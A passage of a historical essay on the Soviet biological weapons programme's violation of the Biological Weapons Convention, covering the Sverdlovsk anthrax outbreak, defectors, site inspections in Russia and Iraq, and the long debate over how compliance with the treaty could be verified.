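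Soviet suspicion persisted after Nixon's announcement. All the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings where officers told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. According to Zilinskas, the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped, but they may not have told their subordinates. Soviet military intelligence also had a record of exaggerating American strength, which helped the generals get money.

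The Soviet story was that the American work had moved to universities and private companies. This was false, but before 1969 the US Army had placed 288 contracts for its biological programme with 73 educational institutions and another 440 with 181 companies. A suspicious Soviet officer could wonder what those laboratories had gone on to do.

American agencies then made the suspicion worse. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army began an operation in 1965 to mislead the Soviet Union about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Garthoff's account centres on Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the messages about biological weapons only in early 1971,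 and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

| Date | American side | Soviet side |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | FBI and Army begin the deception | |
| August 1967 | | Decree calls for preparations to match the American programme |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | |
| 1970 to early 1971 | False messages describe a secret programme | Ovchinnikov reportedly writes his memorandum |
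| Mid-1971 | False messages have stopped | |
| End of 1971 | | Central Committee approves the expansion, on Leitenberg's dating |
| April 1972 | Signs the treaty | Signs the treaty |
| 1973 | | Decrees establish the 15th Directorate |

The deception could have had an effect, because the messages arrived while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were apparently making their case. Garthoff suggests that it helped bring about the Soviet expansion, and his article has a subheading about whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The 2012 history calls the operation "a horrendous mistake". The Bangor Daily News quotes a passage in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas say it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

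Two years after that book appeared, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme. The Central Committee papers never mention the false messages, although Leitenberg concedes that the papers don't show whether the deception influenced the decision. He adds that Soviet intelligence apparently never found a site in the United States where the supposed programme could have been operating.

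The two statements are compatible, because a false report could have increased the work on anthrax without causing the decision to break the treaty. Leitenberg's evidence is also less decisive than his conclusion, since the papers begin fifteen years after the decision and the people he interviewed are unlikely to have taken part in it. The failure to find an American site is more useful, because it makes a false report from 1970 hard to believe as the reason the programme continued for twenty years.

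The messages most likely influenced the debate inside the General Staff. Officers who thought biological weapons useless could point out that the Americans had just given them up. A secret report that the Americans had not really done so would have undermined that argument and helped Smirnov. The deception does not explain why he and Ovchinnikov wanted a larger programme, and Zilinskas does not include it among the six factors he thinks led to the decision.

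### Would inspections have changed the decision?

Inspections could have influenced Moscow by showing that the Americans had stopped, or by making it likely that outsiders would discover the Soviet programme. Whether either effect would have been enough depends on why Moscow expanded its programme.

If Soviet leaders sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating, visits to American laboratories might have removed a reason for the expansion. This idea came close to being tested in August 1972, when Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, led a team of four officials to Fort Detrick, where the Army's former weapons buildings were becoming cancer research laboratories. Petrovsky complained of the "superficiality" of the visit, and the reporter Nicholas Wade, writing in *Science*, thought the visitors unimpressed. The conversion had hardly begun, so they saw much the same building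 that the Army had left. A thorough inspection might have been more convincing, but it would have had to address the suspicion that the work had moved to universities and companies. And if the intelligence chiefs already knew the truth, as Zilinskas believes, better evidence would have mattered only if they passed it on.

Proof that the United States had stopped making biological weapons would have done even less to ease Soviet fears of falling behind. The American lead in molecular biology was real, public and legal. Even if inspectors had confirmed that no American laboratory was making weapons, a Soviet general could still have worried about how quickly one could start. Inspections in the United States would also have been irrelevant to any Soviet plan for fighting China.

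Ovchinnikov's motive had little to do with American compliance. If he wanted money for molecular biology, the obvious remedy was for the government to fund it as medical research. Inspections on Soviet soil would have made it harder to win approval for a weapons programme, but he might then have asked for a large defensive programme, which the treaty allowed. That would have been a better outcome, although the Soviet Union would still have had many of the same skills.

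The risk of exposure would have mattered most in the argument between Smirnov and his opponents. His opponents already said the weapons were unnecessary. With inspections, they could also have argued that the programme might embarrass the Soviet Union just as relations with Washington were improving. Nobody knows how strong the opposition was, so it is unclear whether this would have been enough.

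One of the six factors Zilinskas lists directly concerns the lack of inspections. He thinks Soviet leaders saw a high probability of keeping the programme secret, which would let them surprise an enemy in war while appearing to comply with the treaty in peacetime. If he is right, inspections with a real chance of finding the programme would have reduced its value. Biopreparat would have been especially vulnerable because its usefulness depended on a civilian cover story. But Zilinskas also infers this calculation, and no available document shows a Soviet official deciding to cheat because there were no inspections.

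Together, the explanations suggest that the lack of inspections made the breach easier and cheaper but was not the main reason for it. People in Moscow wanted the programme for money, for their careers and for war. Credible inspections might have made it smaller or tipped a close argument against it, but it is hard to claim more than that. Moscow would also have had to accept inspections, which seems doubtful given that it was planning to expand the programme.

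### What the American renunciation achieved

Nixon's decision is an unusually clear case of unilateral restraint. The United States gave up biological weapons without conditions more than two years before the treaty was signed, and reporters watched it destroy its stocks. If a visible example were enough to persuade a rival to follow, the Soviet Union should have given up its weapons too.

The American renunciation did not lead to Soviet restraint, although it may have come closer than the result suggests, since it gave the doubters on the General Staff a good argument. Their opponents won anyway, possibly with help from false messages from the American side. The case is therefore not a clean test of whether a rival will follow an honest example, because Washington was destroying its weapons in public while some of its agencies were secretly telling Moscow that the United States still had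 a programme. A government that wants others to believe in its restraint has to make sure its intelligence services are not contradicting it.

The Soviet Union is not known to have attacked the United States or its allies with biological weapons after the American renunciation. This outcome was expected under the American reasoning, but it is weak evidence for that reasoning because the two countries never fought the kind of war in which the Soviet General Staff might have used these weapons, and nuclear deterrence remained in place throughout.

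The renunciation also left its supporters with little knowledge of what Moscow was doing. In May 1990 Meselson told the House Judiciary Committee that, to the best of his knowledge, no nation had a stockpile of biological or toxin weapons, but the Soviet Union still had one.

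## What outsiders detected and how they responded

British and American officials had had reason to doubt Meselson's assurance for about six months when he gave it to Congress in May 1990. Vladimir Pasechnik, the Biopreparat institute director who defected in late October 1989, had described the Soviet programme to both governments, which did not present him publicly. Western governments had suspected a violation for ten years before he arrived but could not prove it.

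### Early intelligence

American intelligence on the programme was poor in the treaty's early years. Historians quoted by the Federation of American Scientists call it "meager and often of dubious value" for 1970 to 1979, and only a little better for the following decade.

Vozrozhdeniye Island, the test site in the Aral Sea, shows how hard detection was. According to Smithson, German intelligence files had pointed to the island as a biological test site, and by 1957 American analysts had overhead pictures of what was plainly a military installation. But analysts who reviewed the evidence in 1965 would not classify it as a biological test site, because the test grids looked too small, the airstrip was crude and people lived on another island three miles away. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still called it only a "candidate".

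In 1969 the CIA judged that Soviet officers were sceptical of biological weapons because the effects were slow and unpredictable and the Soviet population was vulnerable to them. It thought Moscow kept some capability to retaliate in kind. Smithson considers this estimate badly wrong, but it was not so unreasonable for 1969, since by Domaradskij's account the Soviet military command had recently considered closing the programme. Western intelligence made a worse mistake over the next few years, when it largely missed the expansion that Moscow had begun.

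### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The first strong clue came from an accident. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million some 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The city was a restricted military area, and news of the deaths took about six months to reach the West.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified American papers, traces the first public report to October 1979, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. That month the CIA also had an émigré's story of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk. Its analysts already suspected an installation in the city, but they wrote that they had too little evidence to blame the deaths on illegal storage of a weapons agent.

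Once they knew where and when to look, American analysts re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and signs of a visit by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov. The United States had therefore held some of the evidence for months without recognising it.

By March 1980 the DIA also had accounts from four Soviet informants. The most useful informant was a doctor who had talked to colleagues about patients whose symptoms did not fit infection through food or a cut in the skin. The agency concluded that the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of biological agents and probably to the development or production of weapons.

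Washington asked Moscow to explain. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from animals with anthrax, and the news agency Tass accused the Americans of trying to spur the arms race. The State Department did not believe the explanation and proposed confidential talks among medical and veterinary specialists. The duty to consult in Article V of the treaty suited such a case, but it gave nobody a right to visit the city, and Moscow did not allow a visit. By August the Americans had given up on the Soviet replies and were arranging consultations with London instead.

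### The argument over the meat

The meat story was a plausible lie because much of it was true. Anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that spring. In April 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented figures of 96 human cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Their death toll was nearly right, while unofficial estimates in American files had run as high as 2,000.

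When the CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence, he noticed a weak point in the American account. Analysts believed that inhaled anthrax caused symptoms within days, but people had kept dying for nearly two months. The analysts explained the later deaths by supposing that some victims had eaten beef from cattle infected by the same cloud. Meselson objected that the intelligence reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and this made him doubt the sources, who were mostly passing on what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time said he had seen nothing unusual.

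The Soviet doctors later reported the intestinal cases that Meselson had noted were missing. In 1988 he called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, although he still wanted a proper investigation, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. CIA analysts remained unconvinced, particularly by the Soviet claim that most of the dead were men because the head of the household always got the largest portion of meat.

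It was harder to answer the scientists who argued that, even if spores had escaped from Compound 19, they might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

A second American accusation made the first less believable. In February 1982 the CIA concluded that Soviet allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia using fungal toxins supplied by Moscow, the so-called "yellow rain". Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found the charge unsubstantiated. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said that estimates of the Soviet programme from these years "went beyond the evidence too many times". Wampler and Blanton point out that the estimates still understated the programme.

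### What the field study found

In 1986 Meselson renewed his requests to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials had already turned down. The first visit took place in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and the second in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published the results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the epidemic from other sources. It had an official list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had used to compensate families. It interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of them, copied names from gravestones, and used pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. In the end it tabulated 66 deaths and 11 survivors. (It dropped three people on the list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified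 man.)

The team then worked out where the patients had been in the first week of April. It had home and workplace locations for 66 of the 77 patients, and it placed most of those with daytime jobs at work and the pensioners at home. It placed 60 of the 66 inside a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

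Five army reservists made it possible to date the release. They lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at a base inside it that began on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. Tainted meat could hardly have produced this pattern, because its buyers would have had to live or work along the path of that day's wind.

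Inhaled spores could also explain the long run of deaths, without any infected beef. Experiments on monkeys had shown decades earlier that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, and the longest incubation period at Sverdlovsk was about six weeks.

American intelligence had therefore been right about the source, but some of its evidence was wrong. The CIA gave weight to reports that Soviet soldiers had dealt with the outbreak almost alone, but the team found that civilian doctors, factory volunteers and fire brigades had done nearly all the work. The DIA had heard that seven or eight reservists died four days after a loud bang. The team found five, the first of whom died on 11 April, nine days after the release.

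Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*. It proved where the spores came from, but not that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The ban depends on purpose, and the quantity of an agent is part of the evidence of purpose.

Experts disagreed widely about how much had escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The range is wide because animal experiments gave conflicting results on how infectious the spores are, and two ways of interpreting them led to estimates 150 times apart. The DIA had said in 1986 that the accident released up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times the team's highest figure. Smithson gives about 100 grams. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" when they heard Meselson's estimate.

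A leak of a gram or less could have come from the vaccine research that officials at Compound 19 said they were doing. But the building could have held more anthrax than escaped through the vent. The best evidence on how much it held comes from Alibek, who said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in the exhaust system. Outsiders could not have learned what the plant was for from the map of victims or from satellite images.

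### What the defectors added

By the late 1980s American analysts had identified at least seven military facilities in the programme. They also suspected, from reading Soviet scientific journals, that scientists were trying to engineer germs. They knew much less about the part of the programme that looked civilian. At Stepnogorsk, the plant in Kazakhstan that took over anthrax production after the accident, an analyst could pick out the bunkers in a photograph, but nothing on the outside of the main buildings showed that they held fermenters. The Americans learned the full extent of the plant only when a team visited in 1995.

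Pasechnik could describe what went on inside such buildings because he had run one. *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, his obituary in The Irish Times, reports that he described Biopreparat as a network of secret laboratories posing as a commercial organisation. Smithson writes that British and American officials had believed that countries with nuclear weapons would do without biological ones. Pasechnik's account contradicted this belief. Washington had reasoned this way about its own weapons in 1969 and had been too ready to expect Moscow to do the same.

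Alibek defected in 1992, the year Yeltsin admitted to the programme, so his testimony was not needed to prove that it had existed. He gave details of its scale and intended use, describing the mobilisation plants, the engineered strains and the plans for war. These were useful because Russia claimed in its 1992 declaration that the programme had never achieved anything of military significance.

How long the violation went undetected depends on what counts as detection. The treaty took effect on 26 March 1975.

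| Standard | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | October 1979: the CIA receives reports of an accident at a suspected weapons site | About 4½ years |
| Formal accusation | 1982: the US government publicly disputes the Soviet account of the outbreak | About 7 years |
| Inside testimony | Late October 1989: Pasechnik defects | About 14½ years |

The first figure is an upper limit, since the CIA was already watching Sverdlovsk when the rumours arrived. The date of the formal accusation is debatable. Washington questioned Moscow in March 1980, which would make the delay five years. The table uses 1982, Smithson's date for the public challenge, because at about that time State Department lawyers were also studying how to formally charge the Soviet Union with a breach.

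The third figure is the most useful for judging the treaty because, for arms control, the detection delay that matters lasts until other parties have evidence they will act on. Only Pasechnik's evidence led the British and American governments to confront the Soviet leadership together and persistently.

### The protests and the admission

The United States was already complaining before Pasechnik defected, but he gave the complaints much firmer support. The State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989), a cable to the US embassy in Moscow about a protest on the treaty, was sent on 18 May 1989, five months before his defection.

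On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow. They met officials including Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister. His notes, which the National Security Archive published, record that the ambassadors told him they had information about a large secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but the May date is more likely to be correct, because Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev followed the next day.

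Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen approaches to the Soviet government about the programme by July 1991, including some by President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their foreign ministers. Gorbachev repeatedly denied to Bush, Thatcher and the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the programme existed. He agreed to let Western experts visit some sites from 1991, but he did not close the programme.

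Leitenberg offers some explanation for this. The Warsaw Pact was dissolving, Moscow was short of food, the Baltic republics and Georgia were demanding independence, and Gorbachev had moved towards the hard-liners in the Kremlin. Soviet military officials also habitually lied to him. Gorbachev may have been too weak to close the programme even if he had wanted to, but that does not explain why he told Bush it did not exist.

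The official answer changed only under a new government, when Yeltsin told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he said that nobody had asked him. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had deceived him about it. By his account, he went to see Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, who telephoned Ustinov and ordered the plant scrapped, but the laboratories moved to another region.

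Leitenberg thinks less well of Yeltsin and writes that the United States forced the admission. On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin issued a decree promising to observe the Biological Weapons Convention. In September a deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, made the plainest confession, saying that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and that offensive work had continued until March 1992. But Yeltsin did not keep his promise to dismiss the officers who had run the programme, and London and Washington said that same month that it was still going on.

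### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had predicted much of this before the treaty existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He addressed the same problem in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

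Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes how Iklé thought a country could respond when another violated a treaty. Restorative measures bring back the military situation that would have existed without the treaty, for instance by building the same forbidden weapon the violator has secretly built. Iklé thought this a poor deterrent, because the violator gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off if it is caught. In his words, it can think "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, but the injured country has to bear the cost of a larger military effort to impose them.

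In the Soviet case, Washington had given up even the weaker threat because it had no use for biological weapons. That reasoning made a treaty without inspections safe for the United States, but it also removed the most obvious penalty for breaking the treaty.

That left political and economic pressure, which Iklé expected an injured government to hesitate over too, because it would have long-term policies that mattered more to it than punishing a past evasion. In 1990 Britain and the United States had several such policies, including the reunification of Germany and arms reductions with Gorbachev, who was already in trouble at home. These policies were probably the main reason they protested in private, although this is an inference from the timing. They may also have wanted to protect what Pasechnik was telling them, and a private protest gave Gorbachev the chance to end the programme without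 public humiliation. According to The Spectator (1993), no British newspaper or magazine had printed Pasechnik's name until January 1993.

This restraint was defensible, but it let Gorbachev deny the programme without public consequences. Smithson argues that Britain and the United States never applied enough political or economic pressure to force the programme to close. The Reagan administration had accused Moscow loudly in the 1980s, when its evidence was circumstantial and its allies had doubts. By 1990 the British and American governments had much better evidence, but they chose not to publicise it.

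The same mismatch helps to explain why no government took the Soviet Union to the Security Council under Article VI. The Soviet veto alone was reason to expect no investigation. An American complaint in the early 1980s would also have rested on Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, and Roberts writes that the failure of the yellow rain charge convinced many allies that they could not rely on American evidence. He adds that other governments must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Most parties to the treaty had little to fear from Soviet biological weapons and would have had to quarrel with a superpower to pursue a complaint.

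By 1990 a complaint would have been much more credible. Moscow could still have vetoed an investigation, but only in public and with a defector ready to contradict it. But a veto would have shown every other party that the treaty offered no remedy against a permanent member of the Security Council, and a government that cared about restraining smaller states might well have preferred to avoid that.

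While the Soviet Union existed, the failure to detect the programme lasted longer than the failure of enforcement. For 14½ years no outside government had evidence good enough to convince a well-informed sceptic such as Meselson, so it would be unfair to call all of that time a failure of enforcement. Pasechnik defected only about two years and two months before the end of the Soviet Union. Enforcement failed throughout those two years, and the Soviet collapse was not much of a success for it either, since the state fell before anyone had made it stop the programme.

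If enforcement means getting Russia to show that the work has ended, enforcement has failed for longer than detection did. The three main military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, more than 24 years after Pasechnik defected. Earlier detection would have helped less than the long delay suggests. A defector in 1979 would have given Western governments ten more years to protest, but they would still have needed a penalty that Moscow feared.

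## Whether inspections would have caught the violation

Before Pasechnik defected, Western governments had no good evidence from inside Soviet facilities, and inspectors might have supplied it. Nobody can say for certain what inspectors would have found in 1980. But British and American teams did enter Biopreparat's institutes in 1991, and United Nations inspectors spent the following years looking for a smaller biological programme in Iraq. In both countries the hosts had something to hide and knew visitors were coming, as Soviet officials would have known under a treaty with inspections.

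### Inside Biopreparat in January 1991

Gorbachev invited the British and Americans to visit in 1990. Diplomats first had to settle how long each visit would last, what counted as a site, what the visitors could record and which vaccinations they needed. Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the visits, explains in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that these talks gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Smithson writes that the Politburo approved visits only to carefully scrubbed sites, and that Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons work should resume afterwards.

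The team visited four institutes, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. At Obolensk, the hosts closed the plague laboratories and some chambers for testing aerosols (clouds of airborne particles), claiming they were under quarantine. At Vektor, the Siberian institute, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the staff said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines for grinding salt. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side during these visits, confirmed after he defected that the hosts had deceived the team.

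Kelly concludes that the visits showed that Pasechnik was accurate but did not produce a "smoking gun". A chamber for exploding aerosols is very hard to explain in a civilian institute. But under the treaty's purpose test, a host who ran out of civilian explanations could still have said the work was defensive.

These visits were easier than ordinary inspections in one respect, because the team had a defector's description of each building. Inspectors arriving in 1980 would not have known which rooms to ask for. The Soviet Union had also built these institutes without expecting inspectors. If the treaty had provided for inspections, the Soviets might have put the most incriminating equipment on military bases from the start. But treaty inspectors might have had a legal right to enter rooms that their hosts wanted to keep shut, which the visitors of 1991 did not have.

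### The Trilateral Statement and its limits

The visits became more formal after the Soviet Union broke up. On 14 September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia issued the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided that the visitors respected commercial secrets. In practice the visitors had to give 24 hours' notice, and each round covered four sites. The statement also provided for working groups on other subjects, such as converting weapons plants to civilian work, but the visits were the only part carried out.

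The inspections began badly. Yeltsin had ordered a commission of inquiry into the Leningrad institute, and it met in November 1992 with British and American observers present. According to Kelly, the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work.

In October 1993 and January 1994 the British and Americans visited plants at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, and went back to Obolensk. The limit of four sites immediately caused an argument about what counted as a site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see, and the Russians would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up a different site. Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors found large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space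 for weapons-filling lines, all of it evidence of activity since 1975.

All three are on the list of plants that the Soviet Union kept ready for wartime production. Staff can learn a cover story and hide papers and cultures, but they cannot easily hide a bombproof factory. Such plants were therefore among the parts of the Soviet programme most exposed to inspection, although they could pass for ordinary industry from the air.

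The Soviet government insisted on inspecting its accusers in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited three American military sites and a vaccine contractor, where it saw decaying storage bunkers, old fermenters, derelict weapons-filling lines and working test grids. The team wrongly claimed that the United States had a mothballed biological arsenal. Some of what it saw was the same kind of equipment that the British and Americans found suspicious in Russia, so inspectors would have needed to know the age, condition and history of these objects to tell the two countries apart.

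Russian teams made more visits in 1994, to two Pfizer sites and a government animal disease centre in the United States, and to Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool. Evans had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and with help from government advisers it satisfied the Russians that it had never done prohibited work. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and let the visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but its reaction alarmed the whole American drug industry.

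The process broke down over the military sites. Russia had promised access only to non-military ones, and the three governments never agreed on rules for the rest. Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their own past programmes in 1994, but Russia's eventual account fell far short of what they expected. Diplomats met again in 1995 without result. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply. Kelly blames Russia for refusing to account for its programme, but he also says all three governments lacked the resolve to continue. The United States and Britain had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed.

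Leitenberg counts three main military institutes that remain closed. Smithson names four military sites, at Yekaterinburg, Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Volgograd, and says that Moscow has spent billions modernising them. Nobody outside Russia can be sure why it keeps them shut. They may contain an offensive programme, or evidence of the old one that would contradict Russia's claim that its work was always defensive. They may also contain ordinary defensive secrets, which most armies would want to protect. No agreement obliges Russia to open them, and it has faced few consequences for refusing.

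### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had about 500 people in its biological weapons programme, compared with some 65,000 in the Soviet one. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up biological, chemical and long-range missile weapons, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect whether it had. Sanctions would remain until Iraq complied.

Saddam Hussein had the biological weapons destroyed before the inspectors could find them, but tried to keep the means of making more. Iraq passed off Al Hakam, a desert plant built to produce biological agents, as a maker of pesticide and animal feed. Smithson reports that Iraqi scientists had to sign a document saying they would be executed if they talked. Western intelligence agencies were little help with Al Hakam. They had not identified the plant before the war, so American bombers had missed it.

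The inspectors made progress by tracing supplies. In 1988, Iraq's Health Ministry had bought about 40 tons of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, from the British company Oxoid. UNSCOM collected sales records from foreign suppliers and compared them with what Iraqi hospitals could have used. The hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of the 40 tons, and Iraq could not account for many tons of it. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but it still denied having put them into weapons.

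On 7 August Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had directed the programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and gave the inspectors a large collection of documents.

Kelly, who also inspected sites in Iraq, says that the Soviet Union and Iraq both denied everything until an important defector exposed them. This is true of Iraq's weapons, but Iraq admitted producing biological agents five weeks before its defector, Kamal, left. Iraq is therefore the best evidence that inspectors can expose a secret biological programme without a defector from inside it.

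The UNSCOM inspectors took about four years, however, even under conditions that no ordinary treaty offers. They could go anywhere in a defeated country and had the use of American U-2 spy planes, and Iraq was losing oil revenue every month that it held out. Inspectors would also have had far fewer imports to trace in the Soviet Union, which supplied its programme mainly from its own industry. Even Iraq learned to make its own growth medium after having trouble importing it in 1990.

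The later history of Iraq shows that the Foreign Office official was right to call it easier to check a specific charge than to prove that nobody was cheating. In 2002 American intelligence judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, larger than the one it had before the 1991 war. Kelly wrote that year that it was only "remotely possible" that Iraq and Russia had both truly ended their programmes. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq no longer had a programme. Iraq had lied so often that its denials could not be trusted, and inspectors who had discovered a great deal about its past programme could not establish whether it had ended.

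### Why biological inspection is hard

Nuclear inspectors can count a country's stock of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, one of which is needed to make a bomb. Both take large and unusual plants to produce, so a country that loses its stock cannot replace it in a few weeks. Because germs reproduce, a state can destroy every filled bomb and every tank of bacteria, as Iraq did in 1991, and still grow a new supply if it keeps a few sealed tubes. Inspectors who confirm that a state has no biological stockpile therefore learn little about whether it will have one months later, unless they also know what it could produce by then.

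Equipment is only slightly more informative. An article on openDemocracy points out that because biology is dual use, what inspectors see in a biotechnology plant may be inconclusive. The chief technician at Al Hakam claimed that its pesticide line could have switched to anthrax within a week. If so, inspectors could have accurately reported that the plant was making pesticide, even though it could have been producing anthrax a week later.

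Inspectors would also have more trouble finding a small programme, which might need only a few rooms in a university or hospital. The world has far too many such rooms to inspect. The Soviet programme was an unusually easy target because preparing for a large war required reserve factories, a test island and tens of thousands of workers. A state that wanted a few kilograms of agent for sabotage would need none of these, so the visits to Berdsk and Omutninsk are weak evidence of whether inspectors would find such a programme.

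### From the experts' list to the American rejection

In September 1991 the parties to the BWC asked a group of government experts to examine possible ways of verifying compliance. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993, and its work is known as VEREX. It was asked to judge the science and technology, and it left the design of an inspection system to others.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) considered 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, comparing trade data and studying satellite pictures. Others required access to a site, including interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and permanent monitoring. The report concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish permitted from prohibited work. Some combinations could do better, because inspectors can compare a declaration with what they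 see, and an interview can explain a suspicious piece of equipment. The report warned that combining measures could not remove every weakness and might sometimes add to the problems.

After the experts had finished, UNSCOM's investigation of growth medium showed how such a combination could work. Neither a sales record nor a hospital's stock list was incriminating on its own, but comparing the two showed that tons of the medium were missing.

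The experts also heard about trial inspections at a vaccine plant, run by the Netherlands and Canada, and at a British pharmaceutical pilot plant. In both cases the governments found that inspectors had not compromised commercial secrets. Because these were friendly exercises, they showed little about whether inspectors could catch a cheat, but they were good evidence against the complaint that inspection must expose a company's secrets, as was the experience of Evans Medical.

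Formal negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text that would have required states to declare certain facilities, allowed visits to check the declarations and provided for investigations of suspected breaches. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that the other governments knew Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well.

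The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, said that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. These objections are compatible, because an honest country with a large drug industry and defence programme would have had the most to declare, while a country that was cheating would have left its weapons plant out of its declaration.

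The Russian visits support the first complaint more than the second. Kelly wanted better inspections, but he doubted that any existing procedure could determine whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. That is a very high standard, and a protocol that fell short of it could still make it riskier to build another Berdsk. The evidence that inspections endanger business was weaker, though Kelly believed the drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits contributed to the decision.

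### The working group and the AI proposal

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the parties created a working group on strengthening the treaty. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven subjects. Others include scientific cooperation, help for victims of an attack and the treaty's finances. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

Some of the scientists advising these talks want to replace a simple verdict of guilty or innocent with a graded scale. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, propose one that runs from full compliance through "in process of building compliance" to deliberate breach. They would combine states' own declarations with public health reports, open-source information and some on-site measures. This would help distinguish a poor country that has not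 passed the necessary laws from one that is hiding something. It would have helped less with the Soviet Union, which had capable institutions and would have filed whatever forms the treaty required. Its reports on the Sverdlovsk outbreak gave a nearly correct number of deaths but a false cause.

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to spend less time analysing the details and more using the political opening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, also welcomed the announcement.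 A critic in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) noted that Trump had given the subject less than two minutes and offered little substance.

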